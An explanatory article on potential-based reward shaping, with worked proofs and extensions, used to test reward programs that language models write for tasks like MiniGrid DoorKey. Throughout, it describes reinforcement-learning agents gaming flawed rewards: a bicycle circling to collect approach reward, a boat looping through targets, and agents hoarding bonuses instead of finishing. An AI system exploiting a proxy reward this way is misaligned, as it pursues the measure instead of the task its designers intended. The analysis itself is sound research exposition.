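# Testing reward terms written by language models with potential-based shaping theory

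## Reward shaping and why language models write it

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total of numerical rewards. Researchers use it to train game players and robot controllers, and to refine language models. The agent's designers must supply the rule that turns events into rewards, but a rule that states the task exactly often gives the agent too little to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, a practice called reward shaping. Since 2023, large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have begun to write the code for these rewards in place of human engineers.

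### States, actions and returns

Researchers test learning algorithms on a task called DoorKey, from a collection of small grid worlds named MiniGrid. A robot stands in a grid of squares divided in two by a wall with a locked door. The key is on the robot's side and the goal square is on the other, so the robot must fetch the key, open the door and walk to the goal.

The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next, including where the robot is, which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is open. In each state the robot takes an *action*. MiniGrid has seven actions (turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle, done). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the robot receives a reward. An *episode* is one attempt,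 which ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time.

The *task reward*, written R, defines what the agent is meant to achieve. Suppose that R is 1 on the step that reaches the goal and 0 on every other step. The agent's aim is then to maximise its *return*, the sum of all the rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.99. A robot that reaches the goal on its 20th step has a return of 0.99¹⁹, or about 0.83. If it arrives on its 60th step, the return is about 0.55. An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return from every state. There may be several optimal policies, since two routes can be equally long, but in this example all of them take a quickest route by way of the key and the door.

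### Sparse rewards and shaping terms

A reward that is zero almost everywhere is *sparse*. Until the robot reaches the goal by luck, every action earns the same reward, so it cannot learn that walking to the key is better than bumping into a wall. If only one sequence of ten actions solved the task, a robot choosing uniformly at random among its seven actions would find it about once in 282 million attempts. In real grids, the robot can take detours and still reach the goal, so the odds are better, but they fall quickly as the task grows longer. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, points out that an agent that initially underestimates the value of its actions may take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal.

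Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured how abruptly this difficulty sets in. They trained agents on DoorKey for 3,000 episodes with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and measured the success rate over the last 100 episodes, averaged over ten runs. With only the task reward, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time on a 5×5 grid but 2.3% of the time on an 8×8 grid, which has the same key, door and goal farther apart. A hand-written reward with intermediate bonuses raised success on the 8×8 grid to 100%. But in FourRooms, another grid world, agents did better with the task reward alone (27.2%) than with the hand-written one (17.7%).

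The delay before the reward also makes learning difficult, even after the first success. The single reward arrives after perhaps fifty actions, and the algorithm has to work out which of them helped. The same final reward follows essential actions, such as picking up the key, and unnecessary ones, such as turning round twice in a corner.

A *dense* reward gives the agent information at most steps. The usual way to get one is to add a *shaping term*, F, to the task reward, R. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it by R alone (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). For the robot, F might be 0.2 for picking up the key, a typical figure according to Wang and colleagues. If the robot can collect this reward only once per episode, it is a *milestone bonus*. The robot now only has to reach the key by chance to learn something,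 and the door is closer from there. The designer could also give a smaller reward at every step on which the robot carries the key, which would make F a *per-step bonus*.

Bahrpeyma uses "shaping" only when the designer adds F to R. A designer can also replace R with another reward. The agent may learn equally well either way, but the mathematical guarantees for shaping apply directly only when F is added to R.

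### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known early warning about shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent controlled a simulated bicycle through nine actions, each a combination of a torque on the handlebars and a shift of the rider's weight. It had to learn to stay upright and, at the same time, to ride to a goal 1,000 metres away. An agent that is still falling over will not reach such a goal by chance, so the two researchers rewarded it for riding towards the goal. They did not penalise it for riding away. In a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reproduces, they report that the bicycle went round and round the place where it had started, in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. They add that their reward function did in fact reward this behaviour.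 (Some later accounts, among them Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, have the bicycle circling the goal.)

The bicycle could earn more reward by circling than by riding to the goal. Suppose the reward had been one unit for each metre of approach, with no discounting. A lap with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 60 metres away again. The reward counts only the approach, so each lap earns about 60 units. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 units once and ends the trip. After 17 laps the circling agent has earned more, and it can continue for as long as it stays upright.

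Klassen simplifies the problem further with an example in which every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains 1 per round trip without limit. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move in the wrong direction, a round trip gives −2, the same as without the added terms.

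That repair follows a general rule. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that a shaping term leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the *potential form*, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, and the *potential function* Φ gives each state a number, usually a guess at how close it is to the goal. The paper also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, a term of any other form may make a worse policy optimal.

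### From engineers to language models

Reward design still involves trial and error despite the theorem. In a survey cited in *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards this way, and 89% called their own rewards suboptimal. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), who conducted the survey, also observed experts at work in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. The experts tended to judge each action in each state on its own, although the algorithms maximise the accumulated reward. (The bicycle reward has this flaw, since every metre towards the goal seems worth rewarding in isolation.) In 2023 several groups used language models to design rewards. One early system, L2R, asked a model to fill in a template describing the desired motion and then set the parameters of prewritten reward functions. *EUREKA*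 and *TEXT2REWARD* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the templates. Their models read a description of the task and the simulator's variables, then return a *reward program*, executable code that computes the reward at each step. The work has since spread well beyond robot arms, and the studies cited in *MLREF* (2026) include reward design for the game Minecraft and for platoons of vehicles.

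A typical reward program for a robot is a weighted sum. Some terms measure distances, for instance from the hand to an object or from the object to its target. Others depend on velocity or penalize moving too fast, and many programs add a bonus when the robot completes a subgoal or the whole task. Ma and colleagues give a program for turning an object in a robot hand that has three terms: 0.5 times a measure of how well the object's orientation matches the target, plus 0.3 times a measure of how close the fingertips are to the object, minus 0.2 times a penalty on rotation speed. The first two terms are highest when the error is zero and shrink as it grows. The program adds them at every step based on the current error, whether or not that error has just decreased. Eureka trains the agent on such a program alone and uses a separate task score to choose among programs. The programs that Wang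 and colleagues studied take the environment's own reward as an input and return a shaped version of it.

### Proxy objectives

Metres of approach and closeness of fingertips may both be *proxy objectives*. A proxy objective correlates with the task, but an agent can increase it while doing worse at the task. A bicycle that approaches its goal usually reaches it, but an agent that rides in circles can keep accumulating metres of approach without arriving. Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a boat-racing game. The designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, and it drove through the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap.

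Definitions of reward hacking differ in how much they count as a failure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) calls a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Being unhackable is a very strict requirement, and it is not obvious at first that any interesting proxy meets it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a case as reward hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it would be under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that knowing a proxy is hackable does not tell us whether the policy it produces is good, poor or disastrous. Judging a reward program therefore requires finding out which policy it makes optimal and how that policy does on the task.

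A small bonus can do a lot of harm, as a three-state example from Marklund and colleagues shows. The agent starts in an ordinary state, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability, say one in a hundred. It then passes through an intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to a goal with a reward of, say, 20, and returns to the ordinary state. An agent that keeps repeating this cycle averages about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the designer mistakenly treats the intermediate state as valuable in itself and gives it a reward of 1, a twentieth of the goal's reward. Under the designer's reward, repeating the cycle averages about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. The agent that maximises this reward therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy can achieve. This result depends on the agent being unable to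 visit the goal often and able to stay in the intermediate state as long as it likes. A task that ends on success always meets the first condition, since the agent can reach the goal only once per episode. Some tasks don't meet the second, for instance because a time limit cuts the stay short.

How often, then, do the reward terms that language models write depart from the potential form? When a term does depart, does the best policy change?

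The robot and its key show that a reward term can leave the optimal policy unchanged even if it is not potential-based. Suppose F adds a bonus b at each step the robot carries the key, γ is 0.99, and the episode has no time limit and ends only when the robot reaches the goal. No potential function reproduces this term, whatever the size of b. If a robot with the key walks to a goal n steps away, it gains the task reward, which has a discounted value of γⁿ⁻¹, and gives up all the bonuses it could have collected after step n, which have a discounted value of γⁿb/(1 − γ). The task reward is worth more exactly when b is less than 1/99, or about 0.0101. The robot's optimal policy is therefore still to take the quickest route to the goal when the bonus is 0.005, but to keep the key and never reach the goal when the bonus is 0.02.

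## The policy-invariance theorem, step by step

The threshold for the key-carrying bonus came from one task with a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which shaping terms are safe when the designer knows the discount factor but not the task reward or how the environment responds to actions. They let the shaping term F depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, and proved a theorem with two halves.

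The sufficiency half starts from a term that has the potential form. If some function Φ of the state satisfies

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every transition, then R + F and R have the same optimal policies, whatever the task reward is and however the environment responds to actions. The necessity half covers every other term. If no such Φ exists, then for some environment and some task reward, no policy that is optimal under R + F is also optimal under R. The restatement in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on choosing input features for machine learning, makes the "some" explicit: there exist a transition function and a reward function for which this happens.

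Φ can be any bounded function, even one that poorly estimates closeness to the goal. Later work also allows Φ to change during training or depend on the action, under extra conditions.

### Proof by adding up the rewards

Suppose Φ in DoorKey is 2 while the robot carries the key and 0 otherwise, including at the goal. With γ = 0.99, the shaping reward for picking up the key is 0.99 × 2 − 0 = 1.98, almost twice the task reward. It is 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 for each further step with the key and 0 − 2 = −2 for the step into the goal. If the robot picks up the key on its 10th step and reaches the goal on its 20th, the discounted contributions are 1.81 for the pickup, −0.16 for the carrying and −1.65 for the last step, which add up to zero. If it keeps the key forever, the penalties for carrying it eventually cancel the 1.81 as well. Only the task reward distinguishes the two policies, so the robot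 should still go to the goal.

The rewards cancel in the same way for any potential. Over the first three steps of a path s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away, and the same happens to γ²Φ(s₂). What remains is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope, and after T steps it equals

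γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the task never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero while Φ stays bounded, so the first part disappears. Shaping then changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose its starting state, so this change is the same for all policies and cannot affect their order.

*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops the analogy with physics that gave the potential its name. A hiker's change in gravitational potential energy depends only on the heights where the walk starts and ends, not on the route. Similarly, the total of a potential-form term along a path depends only on the path's start, its end and, because of discounting, its length.

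Circling therefore gives the agent no advantage. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) compares a potential-form term with one that, like the bicycle reward, rewards approaching the goal but does not penalize retreating. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. On a 9×9 grid, an agent that moves back and forth between two neighbouring squares earns about 0.118 from the one-sided bonus per round trip, which takes six actions including turns. Repeating this forever has a discounted value of about 2.0, more than the task reward for reaching the goal. Under the potential form, an agent that starts where Φ = −0.5 earns about 0.03 per round trip. Repeating the trip forever earns it only 0.5, the same shaping reward it would get by walking to the goal. In 20 training runs with the one-sided bonus, none of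 the agents learned the task.

The γ in F must be the same γ that discounts the agent's return. Parr (2024) observes in the lecture slides *Shaping* that practitioners sometimes leave it out. Without it, the shaping term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which exceeds the potential form by (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a per-step bonus for being in states of high potential. In the DoorKey example, the robot would then receive no penalty for carrying the key, but entering the goal would still bring a penalty of 2 and a task reward of only 1. Its best policy would be to pick up the key and never finish the task.

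### Proof through action values

The theorem also follows from the equation that many learning algorithms try to solve. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in each state. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where E averages over the possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Klassen sets out the proof in a few lines. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the average and take it away again:

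Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The middle of the bracket is now F. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the line becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards it has only one solution, so

Q*(shaped) = Q*(original) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, the state's potential, so the best action stays the best. For example, if pushing forward is worth 0.80 and turning left is worth 0.75 in a state with potential 0.5, shaping changes the values to 0.30 and 0.25.

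The same identity holds for the values of any fixed policy, as Klassen notes, so shaping preserves near-optimal policies too. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return under R + F also falls 0.05 short under R. This matters because training rarely ends at an exact optimum. The identity also suggests that a good choice for Φ(s) is the best return available from s. Every state in the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero, and the agent can find the best action by comparing expected rewards one step ahead. Nobody knows this function before solving the task, but a rough estimate may help.

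The telescoping argument holds for each path separately, so it also covers policies based on partial observations, whereas the classical theorem concerns policies based on the full state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this advantage because their agents see only a small window of the grid, while the potential is calculated from the full map.

### What a term outside the form can do

Suppose a robot can reach an exit through a left or a right corridor, each two steps long. Any potential-form term adds the same total in both, γ²Φ(exit) − Φ(start). No potential can therefore reproduce a term F whose total is 0.3 higher in the left corridor. Adding F to the task reward R changes the robot's best route from right to left if the right corridor is better by 0.1 under R, but not if it is better by 0.5.

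Any term outside the form can cause this kind of conflict. Jenner and colleagues prove that if a term has the same discounted total on all endless paths from the same starting state, it must be the discounted difference of a potential. Any other term therefore has different totals on some two endless paths from one state. A counterexample is an environment where the agent can choose between these two paths, with a task reward that favours the path with the lower total by less than the difference between the totals.

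A term that is not in the potential form may still be harmless in a given environment. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this happens for particular transition probabilities, for instance when the term's expected value is the same for every action in every state. For example, wind might blow a robot left or right from a square with equal probability whatever the robot does, and the term might give 1 for left and −1 for right. If the term gives nothing for the trip back, going left and returning has a higher total than going right and returning, so the term is not in the potential form. Its average is still zero for every policy. The same term could change the optimal policy of a robot strong enough to steer against the wind.

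Knowing something about the environment may not give a designer more safe terms to choose from. Jenner and colleagues consider a designer who knows that some transitions are impossible, such as a robot jumping across a grid, but does not know the probabilities of the others. If the possible transitions allow an environment in which the agent controls where it goes next, potential-based terms are still the only ones that are safe in every environment the designer has not ruled out. This strengthens the 1999 theorem, which established necessity only for a designer who could rule out nothing.

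A reward program, however, runs in one simulator and on one task. If its shaping term doesn't have the potential form, the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to stay the same in every environment, but it may still be right in the one where the program is used. For example, the key-carrying bonus doesn't have the potential form at any size we consider, yet it is harmless at 0.005 and ruinous at 0.02. To show that a term does harm, we have to compare the returns of particular policies in that task, or train an agent and observe its behavior.

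### When episodes end

In a task that ends after T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) does not shrink to zero. It depends on the final state and the length of the episode, and the agent's actions influence both.

Grześ gives an example with a single decision. One action ends the episode in state g₁ with a task reward of 0, and the other ends it in g₂ with a reward of 100. The potential is 1,000 in g₁, 10 in g₂ and 0 in the starting state. Every shaping reward is a discounted difference of these potentials, so the shaped rewards are 1,000γ for g₁ and 100 + 10γ for g₂. Whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.10, the agent prefers g₁, even though its task reward is lower.

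The *terminal condition* fixes this by requiring Φ to be zero in every state where an episode ends. The last shaping reward is then minus the potential of the second-to-last state, which cancels the potential the agent has built up on the way. Omitting the shaping reward on the last step is not enough, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the sum and can distort the choice in the same way. Grześ had proposed that rule in an earlier thesis and withdrew it for this reason.

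The theorem still holds in this example if one treats an end state as a place where the agent stays forever, as Jenner and colleagues do. An agent that stayed in g₁ would receive γΦ(g₁) − Φ(g₁) at every step, which is a small penalty if the potential is positive. Discounted and summed from step T onwards, these terms equal −γᵀΦ(g₁), which cancels the leftover. Training software ends the episode at g₁, so the agent never receives them. Setting the end state's potential to zero has the same effect as applying them all at once on the last step.

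Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops, even in a state that has a different potential when the agent merely passes through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the ordinary potential at their time limit of 324 steps because, they argue, the task has not really ended there. With γ = 0.99, the leftover term is then at most about 0.04 times the largest potential. With a limit of 50 steps, it could be as much as 0.61 times the largest potential, which is enough to matter if the task really ends at the limit and the potential is comparable in size to the task reward.

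The terminal condition preserves the optimal policy, but it can encourage bad behaviour early in training. In one of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, stepping into lava ends the episode with no task reward. Their distance potentials are zero in end states and negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raises the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, this step earns about 0.5 in shaping reward with the straight-line potential, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, but only reaching the goal also earns the task reward, so dying is never optimal. An agent that has not yet learned this still receives the large immediate reward for stepping into lava. With the straight-line potential, agents died in lava more than twice as often early in training.

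### A three-state example

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose using a language model's progress scores as the potential. To check that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, they construct a task with three states, s₀, s₁ and s₂, where s₂ ends the episode. The action "forward" leads from s₀ to s₁ with a reward of 0, and from s₁ to s₂ with a reward of 1. The action "stay" gives a reward of −0.1 and puts the agent in s₀, even if it was in s₁. The discount factor is 0.9.

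Without shaping, an agent that goes forward twice has a return of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent that loops between the first two states receives a reward of −0.1 on every second step, so its return is −0.09/(1 − 0.81), or about −0.47. An agent that always stays in s₀ has a return of −1.

Hounwanou and colleagues then set Φ = 1 in all three states. The episode lasts two steps, so the final term γᵀΦ(s_T) is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, and finishing is worth 0.9 − 1 + 0.81 = 0.71, which is the value they report. Their proof treats that term as vanishing, which would make finishing worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. They tried four potentials, including one with values 10 to 20 times the size of the task reward, and going forward was optimal every time.

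A potential that they did not try reverses the result. Their proposition allows any bounded Φ, so we can set Φ to −2 in s₂ and 0 in the other two states. The step into s₂ now earns 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −0.8, so finishing from s₀ is worth 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.72. Looping never enters s₂, so it is still worth −0.47. The transition rules allow this loop because "stay" leads from s₁ back to s₀. Looping is also better at s₁, where finishing is worth −0.8 and going back is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.47), or about −0.53. The optimal policy under the shaped reward therefore never completes the task. This happens whenever the end state's potential is below about −1.70.

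| Policy from s₀ | No shaping | Φ = 1 everywhere | Φ = −2 in s₂, 0 elsewhere | Φ = 1 in s₀ and s₁, 0 in s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go forward twice and finish | 0.90 | 0.71 | −0.72 | −0.10 |
| Loop between s₀ and s₁ | −0.47 | −1.47 | −0.47 | −1.47 |
| Stay in s₀ | −1.00 | −2.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

Only the last column uses a nonzero potential that satisfies the terminal condition. In that column, every return is exactly 1 lower than without shaping, as the theorem requires.

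The proposed system multiplies scores between 0 and 1 by a positive number, so it would not produce a potential of −2. In this task, a positive potential in s₂ can only make finishing more attractive. But in a task with several endings, a model that gave a bad ending a high score could recreate the example with g₁ and g₂ without any negative numbers. Requiring the potential to be zero in every end state makes the proposition correct for tasks that end.

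### Shaping as a first guess

A wrong potential cannot change which policy is best, but it does influence what an agent tries first. Wiewiora showed exactly how for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s, a), for each action in each state. After a step with reward r, the algorithm changes the table entry by a fraction of the error

r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

the gap between what the step now suggests the action is worth and the old estimate.

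Consider two such learners. One receives the shaping rewards and starts from some initial table. The other receives only the task reward, but each entry in its initial table is higher by Φ(s). Give both the same step. The error of the shaped learner is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

In the unshaped learner's table, the entries for s′ are higher by Φ(s′) and those for s by Φ(s), so its error contains the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and equals the shaped learner's error. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount, and the tables still differ by Φ. By induction, this difference remains as long as the learners have the same experiences. In tasks that end, the argument again requires the terminal condition, because the algorithm fixes the value of an end state at zero regardless of the initial guess.

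The learners will have the same experiences, apart from chance, if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of those values leaves their differences unchanged. The greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value, works this way. So do the usual ways of adding exploration, such as picking a random action some of the time or favouring better actions with a probability that depends on how much better they are. A rule that depends on the absolute size of a value could lead the two learners to act differently.

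So a potential is a first guess at the values, which experience then corrects. If the initial values are too low, the search for a goal can take exponentially long. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic environments, a learner whose initial values are too high needs only polynomial time. Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states therefore changes how such a learner explores, but not which policy is optimal.

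Wiewiora proved the equivalence for Q-learning and extended it to Sarsa and other methods that learn from the same kind of error. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks, where correcting one estimate also changes others. PPO, the algorithm in many of the experiments with generated rewards, uses a network called a critic to estimate the value of each state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that shaping leaves PPO's error signal unchanged if the critic's estimates are lower by exactly Φ than they would be without shaping, the end states have zero potential, the algorithm handles time limits correctly and nothing rescales the rewards. A new critic has to learn this shift from what the agent sees, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar's software also rescales the rewards.

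In their experiments, the choice of potential could matter a lot under these conditions. In the lava task, agents learned faster with a potential based on the shortest walkable path than with the task reward alone, while a potential based on straight-line distance made no clear difference. In a task with walls instead of lava, some agents trained with the shortest-path potential and a narrow field of view got stuck in loops and never learned to reach the goal, even though looping was not optimal under the reward they received.

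## Extensions to changing potentials, actions and arbitrary bonuses

The 1999 theorem covers a potential that stays fixed during training and depends only on the current state. Reward code often does more, such as updating its estimate of progress as data come in, penalising a particular action, or recording whether the robot has already held the key. Researchers have extended the theorem to all these cases, but each extension has a condition that a reward program can easily fail to meet.

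### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, let the potential depend on time. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. The program must therefore subtract the potential that s had on the agent's arrival, even if it has revised that value since. The terms then cancel as before, because the agent gives up on leaving a state exactly what it gained on entering.

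Suppose a program gives a square a potential of 0.5 when the robot enters. The robot then sees a wall that makes the way to the goal longer, and the program lowers the square's potential to 0.3. On the next step, the program must still subtract the original 0.5. If it subtracts the current value, 0.3, the robot keeps an extra 0.2 of reward that is never cancelled. Policies that trigger such revisions more often can then collect more shaping reward.

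Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent can settle on a policy before its potential stops changing, which some researchers had thought impossible, and demonstrated this with random potentials that never settle. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* that these experiments showed no gain in performance, though they were not meant to show one. When the potential changes, Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and initial values no longer holds, because the initial values cannot include later changes. For a single agent, this affects only how it explores.

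The extension allows programs that divide a distance by the largest distance seen so far, or that use a success predictor trained alongside the agent. In both cases, the program must store the old value until the agent's next step.

### Potentials over actions

A potential over states cannot express advice such as "turn left here". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore let the potential depend on the action as well in a 2003 paper, whose result Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, restate. The shaping term becomes

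F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. Shaping now lowers the optimal value of each action by Φ(s, a), which can differ between actions and so change their order.

In the earlier example state, pushing forward is worth 0.80 and turning left 0.75. A designer who wants to encourage pushing forward gives it a potential of 0.1 and turning left a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0.70 and 0.75, so an agent that picks the action with the highest shaped value turns left, against the designer's advice. To choose correctly, the agent must add the potential back and pick the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

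This condition concerns the agent's rule for choosing actions, which a reward program does not control. PPO, for instance, produces action probabilities directly and has no table of action values where a designer could add Φ. The term also depends on the next action, which reward functions do not usually receive. Therefore, even if someone can write down a potential over actions, a fixed penalty for pressing "toggle" passes only if the designer also changes the agent.

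### Potentials over histories and remembered flags

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the state with the history h, the list of states visited so far:

F = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h).

The shaping rewards telescope along any path, leaving Φ(h), which does not depend on the agent's next action. The potential here is a constant times the number of subgoals the agent has reached. With a simpler potential, high only in the subgoal states, the agent would lose the reward for reaching a subgoal as soon as it left. People named subgoals for a four-room maze, a pinball game and a robot picking task, and agents learned faster with the counting potential than with the simpler one.

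A program rarely needs the whole history; one remembered flag, such as "the robot has held the key", may be enough. Bahrpeyma classes such a potential as an ordinary fixed one over a larger state that includes the flag. If the agent cannot see the flag, the path-by-path argument still holds, but learning may be harder because the agent gets different rewards for steps that look the same to it.

Under this extension, a milestone bonus passes the test if the program later subtracts it, as the DoorKey potential for carrying the key did by the time the robot reached the goal. A program that adds 0.2 once and never subtracts it does not have the required form. If the door were already open, such a bonus could make it optimal for the robot to detour to a key it did not need.

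### The attempt to convert any bonus

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a method that would have made most of these distinctions unnecessary. The designer writes any bonus B(s, a), and an algorithm finds a potential for it. While the agent learns the task, a second learner estimates Φ(s, a), the expected discounted total of −B under the agent's current policy. Once this estimate has settled, it satisfies

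Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)].

Rearranging this gives γE[Φ(s′, a′)] − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a), so the shaping reward has the potential form and equals the designer's bonus on average. With potentials over actions, the agent normally has to add Φ back, but Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it only had to add back the initial potential, Φ₀. If Φ₀ is zero everywhere, the agent can simply pick the action with the highest value.

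One experiment used a 20×20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and a bonus of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received the bonus directly got worse over time because they learned to go round in circles and keep collecting it. Agents that received the converted bonus learned faster than agents with no bonus. The method also beat the alternatives at balancing a pole on a cart.

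But the two claims are hard to reconcile. If the shaping reward equals B on average, the agent is effectively training on R + B, the same reward that made the other agents go in circles.

Behboudian and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. A telescoping sum leaves the potential at the point where the sum begins. The 2015 derivation starts the sum at the first step of training, so it leaves Φ₀. But an agent at a later time t compares returns from t onwards, and these leave Φₜ(s, a), the current estimate, which can differ between actions. Starting Φ at zero therefore removes the bias only for the first state and action that the agent encounters. Devlin and Kudenko's result does not have this problem because a potential over states leaves the same amount for every action.

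The 2015 experiments had used only helpful advice, so Behboudian and colleagues tried harmful advice. In a 2×2 grid, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and a "bad expert" gave a bonus of 1 for every move away from the goal. The discount factor was 0.3. From a square next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping away and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.09), or about 1.10. Adding the bonus to the task reward therefore makes never finishing slightly better than finishing.

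Across 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with more exploration at the start. Agents that added back Φₜ did find the optimal policy, but this correction removed the benefit of good advice. When the expert rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that a positive bonus makes Φ more and more negative during training. The agent then adds back a lower value than those that shaped its earlier rewards, so the correction discourages the advised action.

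### Fading the bonus out

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the negated bonus, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the bonus has no influence, so any bonus is acceptable as long as enough training remains for the agent to unlearn bad advice.

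In the 2×2 grid, PIES found the optimal policy despite the bad expert and learned slightly faster with the good one. The speed-up was clearer on the larger grid and the cart-pole task. However, Behboudian and colleagues set the speed of fading according to the quality of the advice. In the 2×2 grid, the bonus disappeared over 5 episodes when the advice was bad and over 50 when it was good. A designer who does not know whether a generated bonus is helpful cannot set the fading speed this way.

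### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Bonuses for exploration, known as intrinsic motivation, typically reward an agent for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. They depend on what the agent has already seen, so a fixed function of the current state cannot express them. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, convert them by paying each bonus Fₙ as usual and taking all of them back at the end. In an episode of N steps, numbered from 0, the reward on the last step is

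−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + Fₙ₋₂/γ), with n = N in the last term.

Dividing by powers of γ offsets the discounting, so the discounted total is zero for every episode. If the robot receives 0.2 for the key on its 10th step and finishes on its 20th, it loses 0.2/0.99¹⁰, or about 0.22, on the last step. The proof requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Most exploration bonuses meet the second requirement, but "empowerment" does not, because it scores a state partly by what the agent could do from there.

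The same paper generalises the method so that the program can subtract each bonus earlier, for example ten steps after adding it. The program can use any schedule that subtracts every bonus exactly once, adjusted for discounting, and never before adding it. Forbes and colleagues prove that, for tasks that end, these schedules cover every optimality-preserving term in the potential form.

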